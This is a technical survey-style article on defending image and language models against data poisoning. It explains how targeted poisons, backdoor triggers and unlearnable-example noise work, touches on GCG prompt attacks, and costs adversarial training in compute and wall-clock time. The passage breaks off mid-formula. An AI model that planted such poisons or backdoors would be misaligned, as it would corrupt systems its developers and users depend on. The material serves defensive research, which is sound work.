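# Adversarial training and data augmentation as defences against data poisoning: compute cost and parallelism

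## Poisoned training data and the two kinds of defence

Data poisoning is tampering with a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves. It became a practical worry once developers began to build training sets from sources they do not control, such as pictures scraped from the web or uploads from users. The best-known cases were crude. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of the field by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), mentions Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that was designed to learn language from its users and picked up offensive statements from them. The attacks in the research literature are harder to spot, because many of them change each picture too slightly for a person to see.

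A developer who has to train on such data anyway can change the training procedure. Before every update of the model, adversarial training searches for the small change to each input that most increases the model's error, then trains on the changed inputs. Data augmentation distorts or mixes the inputs at random and trains on the result. Augmentation adds almost no computation, whereas the adversarial search adds a lot, and its steps must run one after another. Whether adversarial training is worth the extra computation depends on the kind of poisoning the developer fears and the computing time available.

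### What happens in a training step

An image classifier is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights and written θ. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes the standard form, in which each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer gives a probability for each class. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how far the prediction for an image x is from its label y. Training adjusts the weights to make the average loss small.

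It does this in many small updates. The developer draws a minibatch of, say, 128 images and runs them through the layers, which is the forward pass and yields the loss. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, ∇<sub>θ</sub>L, a list saying how much the loss would rise if each weight rose slightly. The update moves every weight a little the other way:

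$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L$$

where η is the learning rate. Much of the research on poisoning uses CIFAR-10, a collection with 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. At 128 pictures per minibatch, one pass through it takes 391 updates, and a run of 200 passes takes about 78,000. Whatever a defence adds to a single update, the developer pays for it 78,000 times.

The backward pass can also continue one stage further, to the pixels, to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇<sub>x</sub>L. This gradient shows how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter while the weights stayed fixed. Adversarial training and many attacks depend on it, though ordinary training does not use it.

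### Three kinds of poisoning

In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to misclassify one chosen test input, which the attacker does not alter. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a hypothetical security system that classifies pictures of luggage. To make one particular bag pass as safe, the attacker slightly alters a few training pictures. A human reviewer notices nothing odd and labels them correctly. The system passes its validation tests and works normally until the bag arrives.

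An attacker could teach the model to classify the bag as safe by adding a picture of it to the training set with the label "safe", but that would be noticeable. The attacker instead adjusts the pixels of correctly labelled pictures of other things until the weight gradient they produce points in roughly the same direction as the gradient that the mislabelled bag would have produced. Every ordinary update on those pictures then also pushes the model towards the wrong answer about the bag.

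A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when an input carries a trigger. Gu and colleagues used a yellow Post-it note as the trigger. Their classifier recognised ordinary stop signs but classified a stop sign with the note on it as a speed-limit sign. They planted this behaviour by adding training pictures that carried the trigger and a false label. The backdoor works on any stop sign, whereas a targeted poison works on one input, but the attacker has to put the note on the sign.

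Availability poisoning targets the model as a whole. The attacker perturbs most or all of the training examples so that a model trained on them learns little of use. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a person who adds faint noise to a selfie before posting it, so that a company that later scrapes the picture gains nothing by training on it. The noise drives the loss on the picture close to zero, leaving nothing for training to correct. The "attacker" here is a person protecting their own photographs, but whoever trains the model faces the same technical problem, and much of the literature still calls that party the defender.

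*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) still uses these categories, separating attacks on availability from attacks that implant a specific behaviour. It also extends them to language models, where the trigger can be a rare word or a pattern of phrasing.

### What the attacker controls

The share of the data that an attacker must alter varies widely between kinds of poisoning. For targeted poisoning, Geiping and colleagues usually allow less than 1% of the training images, and in one set-up only 0.1%, which on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million pictures, is about 1,300 images. In a backdoor experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) put the trigger on either a tenth or all of the pictures in one class, which is 1% or 10% of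 the whole set. Huang and colleagues perturb all of the data in their main experiments.

The perturbation bound, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to an input. Digital images store each colour value of a pixel as a number from 0 to 255, so a bound of 8/255 lets the attacker shift each value by at most 8. Researchers commonly treat that as invisible, though some studies allow 16. A sticker-like trigger can change pixels by any amount, but only a few of them. The 4×4 patch used by Borgnia and colleagues covers 16 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture. Attacks also differ in whether they falsify labels. Checking labels by hand will not expose "clean-label" attacks, because they leave the labels unchanged.

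The attacker's knowledge of the training recipe also matters. Geiping and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the model's architecture but not its random starting weights, the minibatch order or the random crops and flips that developers routinely apply. Adaptive attacks also use knowledge of the defence, and without them a defence has only had a fairly easy test. Borgnia and colleagues, for instance, also craft poisons on a network that they have trained with the defender's own augmentations.

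### Adversarial training and the search inside it

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its usual form. They had a different threat in mind, in which the training data are clean and the attacker alters an input to the finished model. Their objective is

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \right]$$

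Here θ stands for the weights, (x, y) for an image and its label from the data distribution 𝒟, and 𝔼 for the average over that distribution. The perturbation δ has one entry per pixel value, and the size of its largest entry, ‖δ‖<sub>∞</sub>, is at most ε. The inner maximisation attacks the current model by searching for the allowed perturbation with the highest loss. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed images.

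Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the usual approach is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which despite its name climbs the loss here:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\!\left( x^{t} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right) \right)$$

The image after t steps is x<sup>t</sup>, and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry of the input gradient, so each pixel value moves up or down by α. The projection Π<sub>x,ε</sub> then clips any value more than ε from its original value in x back to that limit. The search starts at a random point within the bound and takes K steps, and the developer then does one normal weight update on the resulting image. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a bound of 8, on the 0-to-255 scale, so four steps in the same direction take a pixel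 from its original value to the limit.

Each step of this formula needs its own forward and backward pass, so the amount of computation grows with the number of steps. The steps cannot run in parallel, because each one takes the gradient at the image the previous step produced.

The noise in unlearnable examples comes from nearly the same formula. Huang and colleagues replace the plus sign before α with a minus, so each step lowers the loss instead of raising it.

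### Why a test-time method might blunt poisons

It is not obvious that a defence against doctored test inputs should help against doctored training data. The best argument that it can comes from Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, and it is short. Suppose the attacker moved a clean image x to a poisoned image x̂ without exceeding ε. Then x lies within ε of x̂. A defender who searches everything within ε of x̂ for the highest loss is searching a region that contains x, so

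$$L(\theta, x, y) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, \hat{x}+\delta,\, y)$$

This means that the average loss on clean images can never exceed the average adversarial loss on the poisoned ones. The defender can lower this upper bound without having the clean images.

Tao and colleagues also illustrate the mechanism with a toy case. Each example has one strong feature, which averages +1 or −1 according to the class, and many weak features that average only +η or −η, with η small. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 2η can flip the average of every weak feature to the wrong sign. Ordinary training then gives the weak features weights of the wrong sign, and if there are enough of them, their combined effect exceeds that of the strong one. The best linear classifier under adversarial training ignores the weak features in this case, because a perturbation of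 the permitted size could reverse them.

The guarantee requires the defender's bound to be at least as large as the attacker's, which the defender generally does not know. The inequality can fail if the defender's bound is too small, and a much larger bound may make it uninformative because the adversarial loss will be high whatever the model does. An attacker can also plan for the defence. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) describes noise designed to keep the loss low even during adversarial training. The inequality above implies that such noise should work only where the defender's bound is smaller than the attacker's, or where a low loss on the training images does not carry over to new ones.

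More seriously, the argument concerns average loss on clean data, which is what availability poisoning attacks. A targeted poison barely changes that average, since it aims to cause one wrong answer among thousands of right ones. A backdoor patch changes a few pixels by far more than 8/255, which puts it outside the search region. Standard adversarial training might still help against both by making the model less sensitive to small changes, but this is not guaranteed. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) instead proposes training on simulated poisons, in which the defender crafts poisons within each minibatch and trains the model to give the right answers despite them.

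### Augmentation

Developers have long flipped and cropped their training pictures to get more use out of them. Four stronger augmentations matter as defences.

- Mixup, from Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, takes a weighted average of two images and the same weighted average of their labels. Half a dog laid over half a cat gets the label "half dog, half cat".
- CutMix, from Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, pastes a rectangle from one image into another and divides the label by area.
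- Cutout blanks out a patch of the image and leaves the label alone.
- MaxUp, from Gong, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *MaxUp*, makes several augmented copies of each example, runs all of them forward and trains only on the copy with the highest loss.

None of these methods was invented to stop poisoning. Borgnia and colleagues argue that they can help because a targeted poison has to "gerrymander" the model, creating a small region around the target where the model's answer is wrong. Mixup trains the model to change its answer gradually between one example and another, which leaves less room for such regions. CutMix can disrupt the trigger more directly, because the rectangle it pastes may cut up or cover the trigger. This reasoning is reasonable motivation, but it isn't backed by anything like the inequality of Tao and colleagues.

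MaxUp combines elements of adversarial training and data augmentation. Gong and colleagues call it a "lightweight" variant of adversarial training because it also trains on a worst case. However, it finds that case by picking the worst of several randomly augmented copies of each example, without using an input gradient. The copies are independent, so a developer with enough processors can evaluate them all at once.

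Other defenders filter out training examples that look anomalous, or use differentially private training, which clips the weight gradients and adds noise to them to limit each example's influence.

### How to judge a defence

Poison success is the share of trials in which the attacker achieves their goal. For a targeted attack, a trial usually means training a new model and checking its answer on one image, which takes so much compute that researchers run few trials. Borgnia and colleagues ran 20 for each targeted-attack setting. With 20 trials, a measured rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so small differences between defences may be due to chance. For a backdoor attack, researchers can run many tests on a single model by adding the trigger to every suitable test image.

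Clean accuracy is the share of untampered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. It needs to be read together with poison success, because a defence can always reduce poison success by making the model inaccurate. In availability poisoning, the attacker's aim is to lower clean accuracy, so clean accuracy also measures poison success.

The remaining two measures are the number of arithmetic operations and wall-clock time. The number of operations largely determines how much energy and rented processor time training uses, while wall-clock time is how long the developer waits. Extra processors can shorten the wait without reducing the number of operations, but only where the work splits into parts that can run in parallel. The steps of a PGD search must run one after another.

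## Counting the arithmetic of multi-step adversarial training

The unit of compute here is F, the number of floating-point operations (multiplications and additions) in one forward pass on one minibatch. F grows with the size of the model and the minibatch, but it cancels in the ratio of adversarial to ordinary training compute because both consist of passes through the same model.

### One update

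A layer that multiplies a batch of B inputs by an m × n weight matrix performs about 2mnB operations, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per input. The backward pass adds two matrix multiplications of the same size. One multiplies the incoming gradient by the weights to get the gradient with respect to the layer's input, which the layer below needs for its own backward pass. The other multiplies the incoming gradient by the layer's stored input to get the gradient with respect to the weights. If the forward pass through the whole network takes about F operations, the input gradients and the weight gradients each take about F more, so an ordinary update takes about 3F.

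An attack step needs only a forward pass and the input gradients, which comes to 2F. Relative to ordinary training, K such steps and one normal update cost

$$\frac{2KF + 3F}{3F} = \frac{2K+3}{3}$$

This assumes the code skips the weight gradients during the attack, and it may not. In PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, the standard call for a backward pass computes gradients for everything marked as trainable, including the weights. A developer who puts that call inside the attack loop computes K sets of weight gradients and throws them away. Each attack step then takes 3F of compute, and the ratio rises to K + 1. Requesting only the image gradient avoids this and produces the same perturbation.

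| Attack steps K | Cost with input gradients only | Multiple of ordinary training | Cost with unused weight gradients | Multiple of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5F | 1.7 | 6F | 2 |
| 5 | 13F | 4.3 | 18F | 6 |
| 7 | 17F | 5.7 | 24F | 8 |
| 10 | 23F | 7.7 | 33F | 11 |
| 20 | 43F | 14.3 | 63F | 21 |

The table leaves out the random starting point, the sign function and the clipping, which take a few operations per pixel value and are negligible compared with a pass through the network. With the seven steps that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, a run of 78,000 updates takes about 1.3 million F, against 0.23 million F for ordinary training.

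### Ten steps with the TRADES loss

Many adversarially trained image classifiers use a loss called TRADES, which costs somewhat more per update. It trains the model to be right on the clean image and to give nearly the same prediction on the perturbed one:

$$L(\theta, x, y) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D\big(f_\theta(x),\, f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here f<sub>θ</sub>(x) is the model's list of class probabilities for x, D measures how far apart two such lists are, and β sets the weight on consistency relative to clean accuracy. The attack searches for the perturbation that moves the prediction furthest from the clean one, so it doesn't use the label.

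Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, counted the operations in this procedure with ten attack steps. Their count runs as follows:

- 1F for a forward pass on the clean images, which gives the predictions that the attack tries to move away from.
- 20F for ten attack steps, each with a forward pass and a set of input gradients.
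- 2F for two forward passes, one on the clean images and one on the attacked images, to compute the loss.
- 4F for the backward pass through both sets of images, at 2F each.

The attack therefore requires 21F and the update 6F. The total of 27F is nine times the compute of ordinary training, and PyTorch's operation counter gave the same figure. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that reusing the clean predictions from the start of the attack could save 1F.

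For any number of steps K, TRADES takes (2K + 7)F, which is 4F more than plain PGD training. Ten-step adversarial training can therefore take 7.7 times the compute of ordinary training with plain PGD, 9 times with TRADES, 11 times with plain PGD and wasteful code, or 12.3 times (37F) with TRADES and the same wasteful code. A developer comparing published compute figures needs to know which loss the researchers used and how they wrote the attack loop.

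### A measured case: 45 hours against 4

*Accelerating Adversarial Training on Under-Utilized GPU* (Zhan, Wang and Xiong, IJCAI 2025) cites training times for a WideResNet-34-10, an image classifier with 34 layers and about 46 million weights. On CIFAR-10, it took 45.22 hours to train with PGD and 3.88 hours to train normally. The ratio is about 11.6, well above the 7.7 that the counts above give for ten efficient steps and slightly above the 11 for wasteful ones.

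The timings are older than the citation suggests. *You Only Propagate Once* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reported them as 2,713 and 233 minutes on GeForce GTX 1080 Ti graphics cards. It also reported times for three-step and five-step training, and three points are enough to separate the time taken by an attack step from the rest of the training time.

| Attack steps K | Measured time (minutes) | Expected with input gradients only | Expected with unused weight gradients |
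|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,134 | 699 | 932 |
| 5 | 1,574 | 1,010 | 1,398 |
| 10 | 2,713 | 1,786 | 2,563 |

Going from three attack steps to ten added about 226 minutes for each extra step. An efficient step, which skips the weight gradients, should have added about 155 minutes, and a wasteful one, which computes and discards them, about 233. The timed code therefore seems to have used wasteful steps. Zhang and colleagues also say that 40 attack steps take about 40 times as much computation as regular training, which fits the wasteful formula's figure of 41 and not the efficient formula's 28.

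This reading holds only if both models made the same number of passes through the data. The PGD models made 105. Zhang and colleagues give no figure for the ordinary model, but it can be estimated from the timings. An attack step took about 2.15 minutes per pass. If that step used 3F of compute, 233 minutes of ordinary training at the same speed would have covered about 108 passes, which is close to 105. If it used 2F, ordinary training would have covered about 72 passes, an odd number to choose. Equal passes and wasteful code therefore seem the likelier explanation, though the evidence is circumstantial.

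Subtracting the attack steps leaves about 457 minutes, roughly the time of two ordinary runs, but the formula includes only one. Periodic robustness tests during training might explain the difference. A 20-step attack on the 10,000 test images, implemented in the same wasteful way, takes as long as four passes of ordinary training, so about 25 such tests would be enough. This is a guess, since the published timings come with no breakdown.

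Fixed overheads are a less likely cause. A graphics card spends time launching programs, allocating memory and synchronising, whatever the batch size. Zhan and colleagues found that, in a ten-step attack on a WideResNet-34-10 using a single RTX 4090, this overhead dominated only for batches of up to about 16 images. The 2019 runs used batches of 256 on an older card. For a smaller network, ResNet-18, on four RTX 6000 Ada cards, overhead dominated up to 768 images. In that range, an attack on 768 images takes about as long as an attack on 128, so counting operations predicts time poorly. The formulas work best when the model is large relative to the hardware.

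### From one update to a whole run

Over a whole run, the total depends on the size of the model and the number of images it processes. Bartoldson and colleagues found that one simple formula fits all their ten-step TRADES runs on WideResNets to within 1%:

$$C \approx 7822\, N D$$

where C is the total number of operations, N the number of weights and D the number of training images processed, counting repeats. The constant is easier to understand after dividing it by 27. A forward pass takes about 290 operations per weight for each image, because these networks apply the same weight at many positions in the picture. For other numbers of attack steps, the constant should be roughly 290 × (2K + 7).

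A WideResNet-34-10 that makes 200 passes through CIFAR-10 processes 10 million images, which by this formula takes about 3.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations. Bartoldson and colleagues' best model was a WideResNet-94-16 trained on 500 million images, most of them synthetic. Judging by shallower versions (267 million weights at 70 layers and 316 million at 82), it has about 365 million weights. By the same formula, its training took about 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, about 400 times as many as the smaller run, because the model has eight times the weights and processed fifty times the images.

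Training Llama 7B, an early open language model with 6.7 billion weights, on a trillion words or word fragments took about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations by the usual estimate. Training the robust classifier, which only sorts 32-by-32-pixel images into ten classes, took about one twenty-eighth as many.

The computation produced a model with a robust accuracy of 73.71% on CIFAR-10, the record in 2024 and about three points above the model it was meant to beat. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after an attacker perturbs them, here by up to 8/255 per pixel value using AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Clean accuracy, measured on unperturbed images, was 93.68%.

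The robust accuracy of 74% measures resistance to manipulated test inputs. The developers trained on unpoisoned data, so this figure doesn't show how often poisoning would succeed. The operation counts also apply to a poisoning defence, because the training loop is the same.

An AutoAttack score is also only an upper bound on robustness, since another attack may succeed more often. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, has an example on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. One entry scores 44.78% under AutoAttack, but a different attack lowered its score to 42.25%, so it ranks below a 2023 model with 42.67%.

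### What a larger budget buys

Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a scaling law, an equation that predicts the loss from the size of the model and the amount of data:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

The loss L combines performance on clean and attacked images. A, B, E, α and β are constants fitted to the training runs (this β is unrelated to the one in TRADES). A bigger model shrinks the first term and more data shrinks the second, but neither reduces E. Poor-quality synthetic images raise E, so a developer who cuts costs by generating such images in bulk also lowers the best performance the model can reach.

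With good synthetic data, the best model size grows as about C<sup>0.48</sup> and the best amount of data as about C<sup>0.52</sup>, where C is the training compute. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore train a model about three times as large on about three times as many images. Earlier work used models that were too large for their training compute. The previous best model had 267 million weights and scored 70.69%. With the same training compute, a network with 79 million weights reached 71.59%, and it needs less than a third of the compute to run. The optimum is fairly flat, so a model half the ideal size needs only about 10% more training compute, provided that the developer adds enough data to compensate.

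Every run behind this law used ten attack steps, so the law can't show whether extra compute is better used for more steps or a bigger model. The timings from 2019 help a little. When Zhang and colleagues went from three steps to ten on the WideResNet, training took 2.4 times as long. Robust accuracy against a 20-step attack rose from 39% to 47%, and clean accuracy fell from 90% to 87%. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the number of steps mattered far more. Robust accuracy against a 40-step attack was 42% with five-step training, 77% with ten steps and 97% with forty. The perturbation bound in that experiment was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly ten times the usual 8/255, so a short attack had a much larger region to search. Reducing K saves compute, but how much robust accuracy it loses depends on the bound, and the developer has to test it.

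Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90% under the fitted law, however much computation the developer uses. Reaching human performance, which is also about 90%, would take roughly 10<sup>30</sup> operations with these methods. This estimate extrapolates to nearly a billion times the computation of the largest run, so the exact figure is not very reliable. But even if it is wrong by a factor of a thousand, more computation alone won't close the gap at any realistic price.

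Part of the reason accuracy levels off at 90% seems to be that some attacked test images no longer clearly show the object in their label. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 reviewed the 2,629 attacked images that the best model got wrong and judged 727 of them invalid for this reason. Some showed a different object convincingly enough to fool people. Without the invalid images, the same model scores 79.49%. The panel was small, but its estimate of human accuracy (90.46%) is close to the fitted limit.

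This suggests that a change of 8/255 is not always invisible. An attack within that bound looks like faint noise when it targets a fragile model, but it may have to change what the picture shows to fool a robust one. Preliminary results from the same study suggest that attacks during training can also change what the picture shows, in which case the developer uses 2F of compute per step to produce examples with wrong labels.

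### The same accounting for language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, use the standard approximations for a model with N weights that processes D tokens:

- a forward pass costs 2ND, one multiplication and one addition per weight and token;
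- a full backward pass costs 4ND;
- a backward pass that computes only input gradients costs 2ND.

With F = 2ND, these proportions are the same as for image classifiers, and ordinary training takes 6ND operations, or 3F. The search differs because text is discrete, so an attacker can't adjust a word slightly along the gradient as they could a pixel.

One option is to search over actual tokens. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a common attack of this kind, uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, tries 128 of them with a forward pass each and keeps the best. Changing a single token this way takes about 130F, whereas a PGD step takes 2F and changes every pixel. The training method R2D2 reduces the compute per example by keeping a pool of attacked examples and reusing them, which spreads the combined compute of search and training over all the training examples. Training still accounts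 for less than 3% of the total.

The alternative is to perturb the numbers inside the model. Latent adversarial training runs PGD on the hidden representation at some intermediate layer, where small continuous changes make sense. The backward pass can stop at that layer, which saves a little. If ρ is the fraction of layers that the backward pass crosses, the formula that He and colleagues give for K attack steps simplifies to

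$$C = \big(K(1+\rho) + 7\big)\,F$$

When ρ is 1, this equals the TRADES count of (2K + 7)F, since both methods train on a clean and a perturbed version of every example and need one extra forward pass. For Llama-3.1-8B with eight steps and an attack at layer 4 of 32, ρ is 27/32 and training takes 21.75F of compute, or 7.25 times as much as ordinary training.

He and colleagues compared several methods on classifiers built from language models. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B on IMDB, where the task is to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The compute for ordinary training is 6ND, where N is their weight count of 7.5 billion.

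| Training method | Trillions of operations per 512-token example | Multiple of ordinary training | Success rate of GCG attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 23 | 1 | 97% |
| R2D2 (token search) | 3,750 | 163 | 58% |
| PGD on the input embeddings, 10 steps | 185 | 8.0 | 8% |
| Latent adversarial training, 8 steps | 167 | 7.2 | 2% |
| Low-rank defence, 8 steps | 140 | 6.1 | 15% |

He and colleagues propose the low-rank defence, which freezes the model and trains only a small correction to the hidden representation. The correction has 0.0066% as many trainable values as the model has weights, but total compute on Llama falls by only 16%, because gradients still have to pass through the frozen layers to reach the correction and the eight attack steps take as much compute as before. To reduce the compute for the attack steps too, they run them on a copy of the model with a quarter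 of the neurons in certain layers removed. Their formula reproduces the Llama figure only if no neurons are removed, so the saving on that model appears to come entirely from updating with less compute. Across three models, the average saving is 29.6%.

On Pythia-1.4B, the low-rank defence needed 31.5% fewer operations than latent adversarial training and took 31.8% less time per step. On Qwen2.5-3B, it needed about 41% fewer operations but took only 12.7% less time. He and colleagues attribute this smaller time saving to fixed overheads such as launching programs on the graphics card.

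Token search is sometimes a better use of compute than the table suggests. On a password-matching task with very short inputs, R2D2 cut GCG's success rate against Pythia-1.4B to 4%, while latent adversarial training left it at 88%. Perturbing hidden activations seems to prepare a model poorly for an attack that adds almost as much text as the original prompt contained.

Model size affects adversarial training differently for language models than for image models. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained models with 7.6 million to about 12 billion weights. The larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given robustness, but each example required so much more computation that the total was higher. At every size studied, attacks became more successful when attacker and defender both doubled their computation, although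 the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew.

In all of these language-model experiments, the attacker adds text to the prompt of a finished model. Neither team tested training on poisoned text, so here too only the compute figures carry over to poisoning. Both teams also applied adversarial training to pretrained models, where a sevenfold increase in computation is manageable because the fine-tuning run is short. In one setting that Howe and colleagues report, adversarial training used only 0.001% as much computation as pretraining. A developer who suspects poison in the pretraining text would have to apply the multiple to the pretraining run itself. For a model like Llama 7B, latent adversarial training at 7.25 times the ordinary computation would raise the total from about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations to about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup>.

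## What more processors can and cannot speed up

Extra processors can shorten adversarial training because the work splits easily across images, but the attack steps on each image still have to run in sequence.

### The shortest possible training time

The attack steps are only part of that sequence. The weight update needs the loss on the finished image x<sup>K</sup>, so it has to wait for the last attack step. The attack on the next minibatch has to target the updated weights, so all the attack steps and weight updates in the run have to happen one after another.

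Each link in the chain is a forward pass followed by a backward pass, or a "pair" for short. Ordinary training has one pair per update and adversarial training has K + 1. If U is the number of updates and τ is the shortest time in which the hardware can complete one pair, then

$$\text{wall-clock time} \;\ge\; U\,(K+1)\,\tau$$

Suppose a developer makes 40 passes through 50,000 images in minibatches of 128. That takes 391 updates per pass and 15,640 in total. If each update needs ten forward-backward pairs for the attack plus one for the weight update, and each pair takes 20 milliseconds, adversarial training takes at least 15,640 × 11 × 0.02 seconds, or about 57 minutes, even with unlimited processors. Ordinary training takes about 5 minutes under the same assumptions.

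Twenty milliseconds per forward-backward pair is realistic. Zhan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with ten-step PGD for 120 passes through CIFAR-10 in 162 minutes on four graphics cards, or about 19 milliseconds per pair. Fixed overheads took up most of their attack's running time at this batch size, so more cards of the same kind would hardly have helped, though software with less overhead might have.

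The ratio of the two minimum times is K + 1, which is 11 for ten steps. The ratio of operations is only 7.7 when the code skips unused weight gradients. No other layer uses a given layer's weight gradients, so spare processors can compute them while the backward pass continues. Skipping them during the attack therefore saves operations but hardly lowers the minimum time. TRADES adds operations through extra passes on clean images, but these can run alongside the passes on attacked images, so they add no sequential depth.

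Token search in language models is a more extreme case. GCG needs about 130F to change one token, but 128F of that comes from candidate tests that can all run at once. With enough processors, changing a token takes only as long as one forward-backward pair and one more forward pass.

### What can run side by side

The search on one image doesn't need the result for any other image. (Batch normalisation, a common type of layer that averages statistics over the minibatch, is a partial exception.) A developer with eight processors can give each of them 16 images from a minibatch of 128, and the processors need to exchange weight gradients only once per update. Bhat, Tsipras and Madry (2019), in *Towards Efficient Methods for Training Robust Deep Neural Networks*, write that several graphics cards cannot speed up a single adversarial batch because PGD is "an inherently sequential process", but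 only the steps for each image have to run in sequence.

Random restarts are also independent, so a developer can run several searches on the same image at the same time, each from a different random point, and keep the result with the highest loss. *Batch-in-Batch* (2024) describes a related approach that generates several perturbed versions of each example in parallel.

*ZeroGrad* (2021) reports that 30 passes through CIFAR-10 on one T4 graphics card took 22.5 minutes with a one-step attack, 33.8 minutes with two-step PGD and 124.2 minutes with ten-step PGD. That is about 11.3 minutes per forward-backward pair each time, as the K + 1 rule predicts. MultiGrad, which computes gradients at three random points near each image, took 43.9 minutes, or about four pairs. Three of those pairs are independent, so with three cards MultiGrad should take about as long as the one-step attack. But the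 three gradients all come from the first step of a search, and they can't replace the second and third steps.

The arithmetic inside a layer can also be done in parallel. A graphics card spreads a matrix multiplication over thousands of cores, and a developer can divide a very large layer among several cards. This lowers τ, but the gain is limited because each layer still needs the output of the one before it. *Layer-Parallel Training with GPU Concurrency of Deep Residual Neural Networks* (2020) explains this limit with Amdahl's law, which says that the sequential part of a program limits its maximum speedup. The paper proposes an iterative method that works on many layers at once. If such methods succeed, they will speed up ordinary and adversarial training by the same factor.

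### Adding machines in practice

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) describes an early large run of PGD adversarial training on ImageNet, which used 53 workers with one P100 graphics card each. Each worker handled 32 images, and 50 workers supplied gradients for a batch of 1,600 while the other three served as backups. Training took about six days, equivalent to about 318 days of work for a single card. Accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried was 3.9% with PGD training, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary model.

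Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020), in *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, made a cleaner comparison. They went from two graphics cards to eight but kept the batch at 256 images, so the number of updates stayed the same. Each run trained a ResNet-50 for 150 passes through Restricted ImageNet, a subset of about 258,000 ImageNet pictures.

| Dataset | Training | Hours on 2 cards | Hours on 8 cards | Speedup |
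|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1-step PGD | 2.9 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7-step PGD | 9.1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Ordinary | 17.7 | 8.4 | 2.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1-step PGD | 39.8 | 12.9 | 3.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 7-step PGD | 127.5 | 38.8 | 3.3 |

Using four times as many cards made seven-step training about three times as fast, a larger speedup than ordinary training got. This is probably because seven-step training does eight pairs of forward and backward passes between exchanges of gradients, whereas ordinary training does one. At this scale, extra processors therefore reduced the time seven-step training took from about 7 times that of ordinary training to between 4 and 5 times. That trend can't continue indefinitely, because with eight cards each one already had only 32 images, and Goodwin and colleagues found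 that shrinking the batch on a card saved less and less time per search.

The alternative is to keep every card full and let the total batch grow. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Distributed Adversarial Training to Robustify Deep Neural Networks at Scale*, did this on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and four attack steps. Increasing from 6 cards and a batch of 512 to 36 cards and a batch of 3,072 cut the time for one pass through the data from 6,022 seconds to 1,960, a speedup of 3.1 from six times the hardware. Communication over a slow network took 898 of those seconds, and without it the speedup would have been 5.7. On a cluster with fast links, communication took 15 seconds.

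One-step training gained much less from the same hardware. Its time per pass fell from 1,544 seconds to 1,109, and communication took 859 of those 1,109 seconds. A developer who trains with many attack steps can therefore tolerate a slower network than one who trains with few.

### Why larger batches help only up to a point

Enlarging the batch lowers the minimum time because it reduces the number of updates, U. If the number of passes through the data stays the same, doubling the batch size halves U. With enough processors, each update takes no longer than before.

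A model learns less from a few updates on large batches than from many updates on small ones. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of the gradient, but extra accuracy stops being useful once the estimate is good enough. After that, two small steps in nearly the right direction improve the model more than one step in a slightly better direction. The developer can compensate by taking larger steps, but training becomes unstable if the steps are too large.

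Zhang, Lu and colleagues prove a convergence result that shows the trade-off. After U updates on M machines with B images each, the average squared gradient of the training objective is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{U}} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{MB}} + \varepsilon$$

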